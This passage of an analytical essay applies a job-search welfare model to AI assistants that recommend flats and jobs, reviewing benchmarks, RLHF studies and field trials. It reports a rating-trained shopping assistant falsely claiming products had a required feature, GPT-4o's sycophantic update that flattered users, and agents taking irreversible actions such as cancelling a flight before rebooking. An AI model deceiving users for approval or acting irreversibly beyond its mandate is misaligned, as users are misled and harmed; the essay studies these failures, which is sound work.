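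The cleaner might ask for "flats I can rent", and the assistant might read this as "cheap flats". It could then include flats reserved for students and miss flats that a housing charity lets at reduced rents. If it misses the small flat in the table, she loses the 0.297 of expected surplus from seeing it. If it lists a similar flat that only students can rent, and she believes she has a 15% chance of getting it, she applies 86% of the time and always fails. Seeing that listing lowers her surplus by 0.086 on average.

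The basic model's only assumption about the misreading is that when options are added to a menu, the assistant's reading of the larger menu contains its reading of the smaller one. Kops and Tsakas prove that, under this assumption, an observer who sees only menus and recommendations can check whether a fixed order of preference could explain the recommendations, but often can't tell what that order is. Every recommendation might suit the user even though the assistant's preferences differ from hers. This resembles the inversion problem, with the assistant's behaviour in place of the user's.

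A stricter assumption is that the assistant also never sees one menu as part of another when it isn't. The assistant can then misread a menu only by mistaking options for one another, one for one. An observer can now recover both the preferences and the confusion, but the recommendations may still be useless. Suppose an assistant ranks flat A above B and B above C, but takes A for B, B for C and C for A. If only B and C are available, it thinks it is choosing between C and A and recommends A, which is unavailable. In this example from the paper, the assistant recommends an unavailable option for four of the seven possible menus.

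Kops and Tsakas call an assistant "grounded" if it recommends only options on the menu, which is a minimum standard. They prove that an observer who knows only that an assistant is grounded can learn nothing about its preferences from its choices. So a developer who checks that every recommended flat is available still doesn't know whether the assistant ranks flats in the user's interest. She would learn more by giving the assistant overlapping lists. If it picks A from a list that includes B, it shouldn't pick B from another list that includes A.

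The model has no success probabilities. An option is either on the menu or not, so a flat that the cleaner has a 3% chance of getting counts as fully available. Grounding removes impossible options, but something like Γ is still needed to handle unlikely ones.

### Whether assistants notice that an option is closed

The best current models usually notice a single obstacle when the user mentions it. They do worse when the user doesn't mention it, when there are several obstacles, or when the model has to stop partway through a task.

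Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, tested 18 models on the Goal Displacement Benchmark, their set of 230 invented requests for advice in nine areas of life, including housing. In 130 "trap" scenarios, some fact, such as an eligibility cut-off, makes the obvious answer wrong. Half of these belong to a "feasibility override" family, in which the user shows no distress. A good answer names the obstacle and suggests an alternative, while a bad one encourages the plan as if the obstacle weren't there.

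The raters scored each answer by imagining it without the sentences that only offered support. The answer failed if little or nothing useful remained. Failure rates across all trap scenarios ranged from 0% to 37.7%. The next table gives the rates for the feasibility-override family.

| Models | Failures |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
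| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.5% |
| Four larger open models | 3.1% to 9.2% |
| Three small open models | 6.2% to 21.5% |
| GPT-4o | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.3% |

OpenAI's models went from some of the worst results with GPT-4o to perfect ones with GPT-5.4, so the problem isn't inherent to language models. But a score of 0% means only that comforting words didn't displace the substance. An answer full of practical steps towards an impossible goal could also pass, so Ariel and Laban rate attention to the obstacle on a separate scale.

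People often leave their main obstacle out of a request because they take it for granted. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) contains 400 such requests, based on reports by the United Nations and human rights organisations. In one, a doctoral student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that misses the ban may suggest an emergency visa. The benchmark follows the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people's welfare depends on what they can actually do, and that a formal right may add little to it. In the job-search model, a right that someone can't safely use is an option with a low success probability or a very high cost of trying.

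An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. All 15 models scored higher for understanding the user's situation than for giving advice she could act on, by 24% on average. The gap was smallest for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 4.41 and 4.17. The two scales may not be equivalent, so the size of the gap matters less than the fact that every model had one. The safety scores are more worrying, because no model averaged more than 3.1. Most of the scenarios involve severe constraints in poorer countries, which makes them a harder test than an ordinary search for a flat.

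Several obstacles can also apply at once. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives an example based on United States public housing rules. A family has more than the permitted $100,000 in assets and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact bars it from public housing. A model correctly told the family that its assets were too high. If the family fixes only that, its next application will fail because of the home. Its probability of success stays at zero until it removes both obstacles, so an assistant that spots only one could badly overestimate the family's chances.

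The study gave 20 models the rules, a request and a refusal, and asked them to explain the refusal. It then checked whether changing the facts cited in the explanation could reverse the decision. When a refusal had more than one reason, the five most advanced models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 92% to 99% of the time. When it had four or more, they averaged 84%. Small open models passed 23% to 70% of the time, but did better when prompted for every rule that caused the refusal.

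Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model in the study, passed the housing cases every time when it had the eligibility rules and 15% of the time when it didn't. An assistant should therefore look up the rules before it ranks public housing, rather than rely on its general knowledge.

An explanation can also pass without giving advice that works. It passes if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, even if it never names that change. When 13 of the models, most of them small open models, addressed the applicant directly, their specific advice worked as written only 8% to 56% of the time.

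Assistants that use software tools can also fail by starting a task they lack the means to finish. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that AI agents had completed and removed the tools that every successful attempt had used, such as a payment service. This produced 1,036 tasks, and human reviewers found that about 95% of a sample were impossible. Each model was instructed to decide whether a task was feasible before starting it, but the models still went ahead with many of the impossible tasks, from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for a small Qwen model.

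When one model planned the task and another carried it out, the rate fell sharply, to between 2.6% and 19.6%, probably because the planner had to list the necessary tools before the other model used them. An assistant helping someone rent a flat could similarly list what the landlord requires before it recommends an application.

It isn't clear how much harm the failures did. The paper also counts the impossible tasks that models somehow completed, and in every case that count matches the number of tasks they wrongly continued. Either all the continued attempts succeeded, perhaps from memorised answers, or one of the tables is mislabelled. The tasks also had a fixed set of tools, whereas a real assistant can often look for another way to do the task.

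### When nothing meets every requirement

When someone on a low income searches for a flat, often none meets all their requirements. The assistant then has to decide which requirement to drop. *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tests this with about 120 searches of a car catalogue. No car meets all of the buyer's requirements, and the assistant has to infer from the conversation which requirement matters least to her.

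Simple repair methods often dropped the wrong requirement. In the hardest setting, a method based on a logical solver, which looks for any change that makes the search succeed, chose the right requirement to drop at most 15% of the time. When the model read the whole conversation and weighted each requirement by its importance to the buyer, it chose correctly 32% to 66% of the time. Kurmaz tested only three small models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, so these figures are weak evidence of what a leading assistant can do. But a better model would still make mistakes if it dropped whichever requirement was easiest to drop.

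If the utilities are right, a ranking by Γ automatically accounts for missing features, because a home that lacks something important has a lower utility. The cleaner might accept a longer journey but not a shared bathroom. However, the assistant shouldn't exceed a hard limit, such as a maximum rent of 700 euros a month, to get a better kitchen.

### When the assistant acts without asking

Γ depends on the user's freedom to look at an option and decline it. Under delegation, the assistant makes the attempt without showing her the option, so she loses that freedom. Bied and colleagues don't analyse delegation, so the calculations here extend their model.

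If the assistant applies whatever her taste shock is, and she has to accept the result, her expected gain is *p*Δ instead of Γ. In the first worked example (σ = 1, Δ = −0.5 and *p* = 0.2), that means −0.10 instead of 0.095. The difference between the two scores is the value of asking first:

Γ − pΔ = pσ log(1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

In this example, the value of asking first would fall from 0.195 to 0.010 if Δ were 3, because she would almost certainly say yes. It is also small for a good option when σ is small, meaning the assistant knows her tastes well. An assistant should ask first whenever this value is greater than the trouble of answering.

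Delegation can also reverse a ranking, because the user's freedom to decline is worth more for an option she is likely to get. Suppose one option has Δ = 1 and *p* = 0.2, and another has Δ = 0.3 and *p* = 0.5. If the assistant shows her both, their values are 0.263 and 0.427, so the second option ranks higher. If the assistant applies without asking her, their values are 0.20 and 0.15, so the first ranks higher.

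All this matters less because she can still look at the flat or the job after the other side has said yes, and turn it down if she doesn't like it. The table below returns to the first worked example, with rejection assumed to do her no harm, so she loses only the effort of applying. In the last column, the assistant has reduced that effort to zero.

| Arrangement | Applying costs 0.1 | Applying is free |
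|---|---|---|
| The assistant shows her the option, and she decides | 0.095 | 0.139 |
| The assistant applies, and she can refuse the offer | 0.039 | 0.139 |
| The assistant applies, and she must accept | −0.10 | 0 |

If applications are free and she can refuse any offer, she loses nothing when the assistant applies before asking her. But she would turn down half of the offers, wasting the time of the landlords or employers who made them. If many assistants did this, they would add to the congestion that easy applications cause. In some countries, an unemployed person who turns down a suitable job may also lose benefits.

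A right to refuse doesn't help if the assistant has already done something it can't undo. This matters for assistants such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that people can connect to their email and messaging accounts. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, some of them through OpenClaw, on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The model should act in one task of each pair. The other task differs in a single detail that makes acting wrong, such as a missing instruction or conflicting records. A model that always acts or always refuses therefore gets no pair right.

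The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. Some agents noticed the problem only after acting. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled the flight and then found they couldn't make the new booking. The newest models in the test, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors that may do better.

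An assistant could make the same mistake with a home by giving notice on the user's old one before securing the new one. In the job-search model, a failed attempt leaves the user where she was, apart from the costs of applying and rejection. Here, she would also lose her outside option, the old home. An assistant that scores an action by *p*Δ needs to subtract that loss too, multiplied by the chance of failure.

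### Reasons to show an option she can't get

As the success probability approaches zero, so does Γ. A strict ranking therefore puts the impossible options last, and a short list leaves them out. This is usually what someone wants when she asks where to apply this week. But the ranking assumes that an option is worth suggesting only if she can obtain it, which isn't true of every request.

The cleaner may want to know what the market is like. In the job-search model, correcting a mistaken picture of the market doesn't change the ranking, but the ranking could affect how much she learns about it. If the assistant shows her only rooms she is likely to get, she may conclude that there are no flats near the hospital, when there are many she can't afford. She might then never consider asking for a rent subsidy or looking for better-paid work.

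An option that is closed today may also be open later. Suppose she has no chance of getting the flat near the hospital without a guarantor, but a 30% chance with one. With a guarantor, seeing the flat would be worth 1.11, more than three times as much as anything on her current list. If finding a guarantor takes a year, the value today is about 1.05, before subtracting the effort of finding one and adjusting for the chance that she settles elsewhere first. Because the model treats *p* as fixed, it gives the flat a value of zero, so the ranking misses the option where planning would help her most. The same is true of a nursing job for someone who could train as a nurse.

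People like to look at homes they will never live in, and some work harder because they have a distant goal. An assistant that removed all such homes without being asked would be deciding which hopes are realistic. It might also underestimate a renter's chances and hide a flat she could have got. She would then never apply, and nobody would discover the mistake. If the landlord would have rejected her unlawfully, hiding the flat would also prevent her from complaining.

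The main counterargument is that overconfident users lose time and money on long shots. An assistant can reduce this risk more easily than a ranked list can, because it can explain each option. It could recommend the shared house and the small flat for this week, then mention that there are also flats near the hospital, but that she would need a guarantor, and explain how to find one. Eligibility rules make the clearest explanations, since "you need a guarantor" is easier to act on than "you have a 3% chance".

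This works only if the assistant can tell what the user is asking for, and models sometimes misjudge that. Ariel and Laban included 35 scenarios in which a distressed person wanted only sympathy. DeepSeek-V3 failed none of the trap scenarios but gave unwanted practical advice in 23% of the sympathy scenarios. Similarly, an assistant that always ranks by Γ could answer "What is it like to rent near the hospital?" with a list of rooms on the other side of town.

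## What an AI assistant can learn about whether its advice worked

To rank suggestions by Γ, an AI assistant has to learn from what happened after earlier suggestions. Bied and colleagues could do this for vacancies because France Travail's records show what each job seeker saw, clicked on and applied for, and often whether she got the job. An assistant's developer has far more information about what the user said, but usually can't see whether she went on to contact the landlord or send the application.

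### What each record reveals

When OpenAI tests a new version of ChatGPT on a small number of users, it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A developer may also see a purchase or booking if the user completes it through the assistant.

| Part of the model | France Travail's records | An assistant developer's records |
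|---|---|---|
| Utility, *U* | Stated criteria, and the pay and conditions in the advertisement | What the user says she wants, and why |
| Outside option | Little beyond the fact that she is looking for work | Whatever she mentions about her situation |
| Application probability, p_a | Applications per vacancy shown | Only attempts she makes through the assistant |
| Success probability, *p* | Hires per application | Only results that she or a connected service reports |
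| Joint hiring probability, p_h | Hires per vacancy shown | Completed purchases and bookings per suggestion |
| Cost of applying and rejection, k̄ + R̄ | An estimate from how applications vary with *p* | Occasional remarks about effort or disappointment |

The conversation is the better source for utility and the outside option, but it reveals little about anything that happens later.

Purchases reveal less about whether advice worked than they seem to. Shops sell to almost anyone who pays, so a purchase provides no information about whether a user can get something that requires someone else's approval, such as a job. It also doesn't show whether the buyer was happy with it a month later.

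Return visits are even harder to interpret. Suppose one renter finds a flat in the first week and stops asking, while another gets six rejections and comes back after each one. A developer that counted return visits as a sign of success would conclude that the assistant served the second renter better.

### Ratings given before the outcome

A rating could, in principle, be more informative than an application because it can show how much the user expected to gain, while an application shows only that she expected to gain something. But a rating still measures her expectations, which the assistant's answer influences.

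Vacancy A from the earlier comparison is a job with a utility of 3 and a 2% chance of success. If the assistant convinces a job seeker that her chance is 20%, she expects to gain 0.516 on average from seeing the vacancy, although seeing it actually does her slightly more harm than good. If she rates the suggestion by what she expects to gain, false encouragement improves the rating and makes her worse off.

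Developers train assistants partly on people's judgments of their answers, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then adjusts the assistant to produce answers that this model scores highly. The people who compare the answers usually haven't tried the advice.

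*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what such training does to a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the features and prices of three products, and the customer, played by a larger language model, had to ask about them. The customer could buy one product or nothing. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without a required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

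When the simulated customer rated the conversation straight away, training raised the ratings but made the purchases worse. In one example, the assistant told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it, although none did.

The researchers instead delay the rating. The simulated customer decides what to buy, finds out whether the product has the required feature, and only then rates the assistant. Exaggerating no longer raises the rating, because the assistant's description can't change whether the product has the feature.

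The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with one of the two trained assistants.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers who chose to return the product) | 64% | 23% |

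People initially liked the two assistants about equally, but those who used the first assistant would have done better on average if they had bought nothing. A developer who saw only the first row of the table would have had no reason to prefer the second assistant.

The study used small models, and its participants shopped for products that met requirements the researchers had given them. It also covered only products that anyone could buy. For a job or a flat, the simulator would have to supply the chance of success, which the developer doesn't know. Liang and colleagues show that an inaccurate simulator still gives the assistant no incentive to deceive. But if the simulator assumed a 20% chance for vacancy A, the assistant would learn to rank it first of the four vacancies in the earlier comparison, although it belongs last.

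OpenAI ran into the problem with ratings on a much larger scale. On April 24, 2025, it began to release an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it four days later. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used in training. OpenAI believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

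Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because users in the small trial seemed to like it. The trial couldn't reveal the fault because it measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users later discover that the advice was bad, but a renter who never hears about a flat she could have got may stay satisfied indefinitely.

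Expert ratings have the same timing problem as user ratings. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2026), Kumar, Chahal and colleagues asked people experienced in giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, to compare answers to 50 requests for help with self-discipline. The raters preferred the answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the most popular human replies on Reddit, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. But nobody had tried the advice, so the ratings of long-term benefit were forecasts.

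### Following people after the conversation

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The 2,302 participants each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

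By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the assistant's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group. Some participants may therefore have counted very small steps as following advice, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Still, people seemed willing to act on serious matters, since more than 60% reported following advice that the researchers' software classed as high-stakes.

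The advice had no detectable lasting benefit compared with a chat about hobbies. Participants who discussed a problem felt worse than the control group immediately afterwards, and the two groups felt about the same three weeks later. People who followed advice felt better than people who didn't, but this was equally true in the control group, so those who followed it may simply have been more motivated from the start. A general measure of well-being at three weeks would also miss benefits that take longer, such as a better job.

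Some of the assistants had access to personal details, such as the user's answers to a questionnaire. This raised the share of users who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Their well-being at the follow-up was slightly higher than that of people who used the other assistants, but no higher than in the control group. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the details made the advice more feasible, but the trial didn't measure feasibility. People were more likely to follow advice when the assistant had flattered them more, so a high rate of following could reflect flattery as well as good advice.

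But people don't follow all the advice they get. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification.

### Stronger and weaker businesses in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a small-business trial that measured financial results as well as feelings. The researchers recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs and gave a random half access to an assistant built on GPT-4. The rest received ordinary business guides, which hardly anyone used. The researchers then asked about revenue and profits four times over two months.

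The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no clear average effect. Businesses that started out weaker did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant. Stronger ones may have done over 15% better, though that estimate is less certain.

The weaker and stronger businesses differed in which suggestions they chose. Their owners asked similar questions, received similar suggestions and changed their businesses in response. In the control group, 41% of the weaker businesses mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, and access to the assistant raised this by 12 percentage points. Stronger businesses with the assistant more often described specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. Being unable to afford to act on the advice probably doesn't explain why the weaker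 businesses did worse than before, because a business that takes no action should do about as well as it did before.

Otis and colleagues had also told the assistant that its users had limited resources and that it should avoid costly solutions, so it's less likely that the advice was simply unaffordable. But the weaker businesses may have been able to afford only the cheapest suggestions, and the study didn't record why people rejected the others. It also doesn't prove that discounts and advertising caused the losses. Strong businesses in the control group mentioned them even more often, at 55%, so these tactics can't be harmful for everyone.

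In the job-search model, this is mainly a mistake about utility. Any shopkeeper can cut her prices, so the attempt will almost certainly succeed, but she may end up worse off. The model assumes users will decline options that don't suit them, and these entrepreneurs apparently couldn't always tell which ones those were.

The assistant's developer would have had trouble noticing the harm. The researchers trained a model to guess from an entrepreneur's messages whether the business was weak or strong. It was right 49% of the time, slightly less often than if it had always guessed the larger group. The harm was discovered only because someone asked about revenue and profits.

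### Trials with job seekers

Trials with job seekers also suggest that early signs of success can mislead. In *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?* (2026), Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues studied 212,277 people in France and encouraged a random 56% of them to use Bob Emploi, an automated website designed to give personalised advice and coaching. Users felt more supported in their search, but the site had no effect on employment over 18 months. Ben Dhia and colleagues suggest that such sites may need to recommend specific jobs as well.

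*AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026), a news item from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, reports on experiments by economists at Tilburg University. Job seekers with access to ChatGPT wrote better cover letters, but this didn't improve their chances of getting a job. The AI mostly polished the generic parts, while recruiters paid more attention to personal motivation and clear writing. A developer that scored only the letters would have recorded an improvement without learning that it didn't help applicants get jobs.

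An ongoing trial comes closer to measuring the terms of the model. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (Baier, 2026) compares career guidance from an AI tool, a human mentor, both or neither among about 4,000 young job seekers. Before the guidance, participants state how much they care about different features of a job. Six to nine months later, Baier will use those preferences to score the job each person has, so the guidance can't affect this measure of utility by changing what people say they want.

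Everyone who uses the AI tool gets a recommendation, and half also get a conversation that helps them plan and act. Baier holds the recommendation fixed, so any difference between the two halves should come from the conversation. If the conversation only persuades people, they should act more at first but also show more regret and give up sooner. The trial runs until July 2027.

### When most people follow the advice

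Bied and colleagues conclude that ranking vacancies by applications instead of welfare left job seekers in France only modestly worse off. Predicted hires were an even closer substitute for Γ there, because people applied for fewer than 1% of the vacancies they saw.

People may act on an AI assistant's suggestions much more often than job seekers act on job recommendations. In the June 2023 experiment, at most 7% of the people who received the most successful type of list applied for anything on it. In the UK trial, three quarters reported following advice from a single conversation.

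If individual suggestions have such high rates, predicted successes are a poor substitute for Γ. A suggestion that 50% of users follow could lead to over 80% more successes than one that 90% follow and still be worth less to them. This is because *m*, the average gain from success among those who try, is much higher for the second suggestion. With rates of 0.5% and 0.9%, the first could lead to only 0.2% more successes and still be worth less.

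The UK figure probably overstates the problem, because it counts anyone who followed some of the advice. If each conversation contained ten suggestions and people decided on each one independently, a 13% chance of following each would produce the 75.6%. At 13%, *m* is 1.07, which is still further from 1 than in France, but the error would usually be small.

If every option is certain to succeed, as with taking a daily walk, Γ depends only on the share of people who follow the suggestion. Ranking by that share then gives the right order if people judge the options correctly and their tastes vary by the same amount for each. The order goes wrong when an assistant compares daily walks with job applications, or easy applications with hopeless ones.

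Persuasion can also inflate the estimate of Γ. The formula that computes Γ from behaviour multiplies *p* by −log(1 − p_a), which rises steeply when nearly everyone follows the advice. If warmer wording raised the share of users following the advice from 90% to 95%, the formula would raise the suggestion's value by 30%, although the option itself hadn't changed. An assistant trained to maximise this score would have a strong incentive to persuade.

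### Ways to collect the missing outcomes

The simplest remedy is for the assistant to ask the user, a few weeks after suggesting a flat, whether she applied, what the landlord decided and whether she is happy there. The answers would help it estimate the application probability, the success probability and the utility. But only some users would reply, and their answers may not be representative.

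Suppose 5% of applicants get a flat. If 60% of the successful applicants and only 20% of the others reply when asked about the outcome, the developer will calculate a success rate of 14%. If these response rates are reversed because successful applicants stop using the assistant, the developer will calculate 1.7%. Having more users won't correct either error, because the response rates will still differ between the two groups.

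Response rates to follow-up surveys vary widely. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) studied people who use the chatbot service Character.AI, and only 37% of them answered a second survey about a year after the first. The researchers applied a statistical correction for possible differences between those who dropped out and those who stayed. In the Kenyan business trial, 97% of participants completed all four later surveys. But Otis and colleagues had admitted only people who had already completed three surveys, and they paid participants up to a little over a dollar in phone credit per survey.

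A developer could similarly pay a small random sample of users to answer and follow up with them repeatedly, which would probably be more useful than asking everyone. The developer would still need many answers about each type of option. Distinguishing a 2% success rate from a 4% one takes about 1,100 applications in each group, so at a 37% response rate the developer would have to ask about 3,000 applicants in each.

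Linking an assistant to the systems that handle applications avoids most of the selective reporting. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) shows how complete such records can be, since the Swiss trial obtained three-year employment histories for 2,000 of 2,050 refugee cases. The researchers behind Bob Emploi explain in a VoxEU column that they also followed employment through the public agency's data.

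A commercial assistant would need agreements with many employers, landlords and agencies, and the privacy risk is greater than for a survey. The developer could end up with a record of every rejection a person has received, alongside what she said in private about her health or debts. A partner could instead send only totals, such as the number of applicants and acceptances for each type of flat. The developer could use these totals to estimate an average *p*, but not one user's own chances. An assistant that has outcomes only from its partners may also come to favour the options it has the most data on.

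Randomising suggestions is the best way to find out whether a suggestion causes a better outcome. The assistant can do this without giving bad advice by randomising between options with nearly equal scores. For the cleaner who can stay in her friend's spare room, ranking the shared house above the small flat would lower her expected surplus by at most 0.024, if the estimates are right. But randomisation helps only if the developer measures something that matters, because a comparison based on thumbs-up ratings would still favour flattery.

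Finding out whether advice worked can also be slow. The Swiss trial enrolled people for three and a half years and then needed three years of employment data. A developer would have replaced its model several times by then. Results about options should last longer than results about models. For example, how often a landlord accepts tenants on low incomes doesn't depend much on which assistant referred them.

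Stated constraints are the easiest to learn, since the assistant can ask about them before it suggests anything. By asking about income or a guarantor, it can find out that the user's chance of getting a particular flat is zero, without any data on earlier applicants. But it can't use the answer to tell a 3% chance from a 15% one. General constraints are of limited use. In the Kenyan assistant's instructions, "limited resources" described every user, so it didn't help the assistant tell one business from another.

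People may leave out an obstacle because they take it for granted, and specific questions help with this. They may also conceal an obstacle, such as their immigration status, because they fear who will see it. In that case, the assistant could show a renter the landlord's requirements and let her check them herself, so that she never has to reveal which one she fails to meet.
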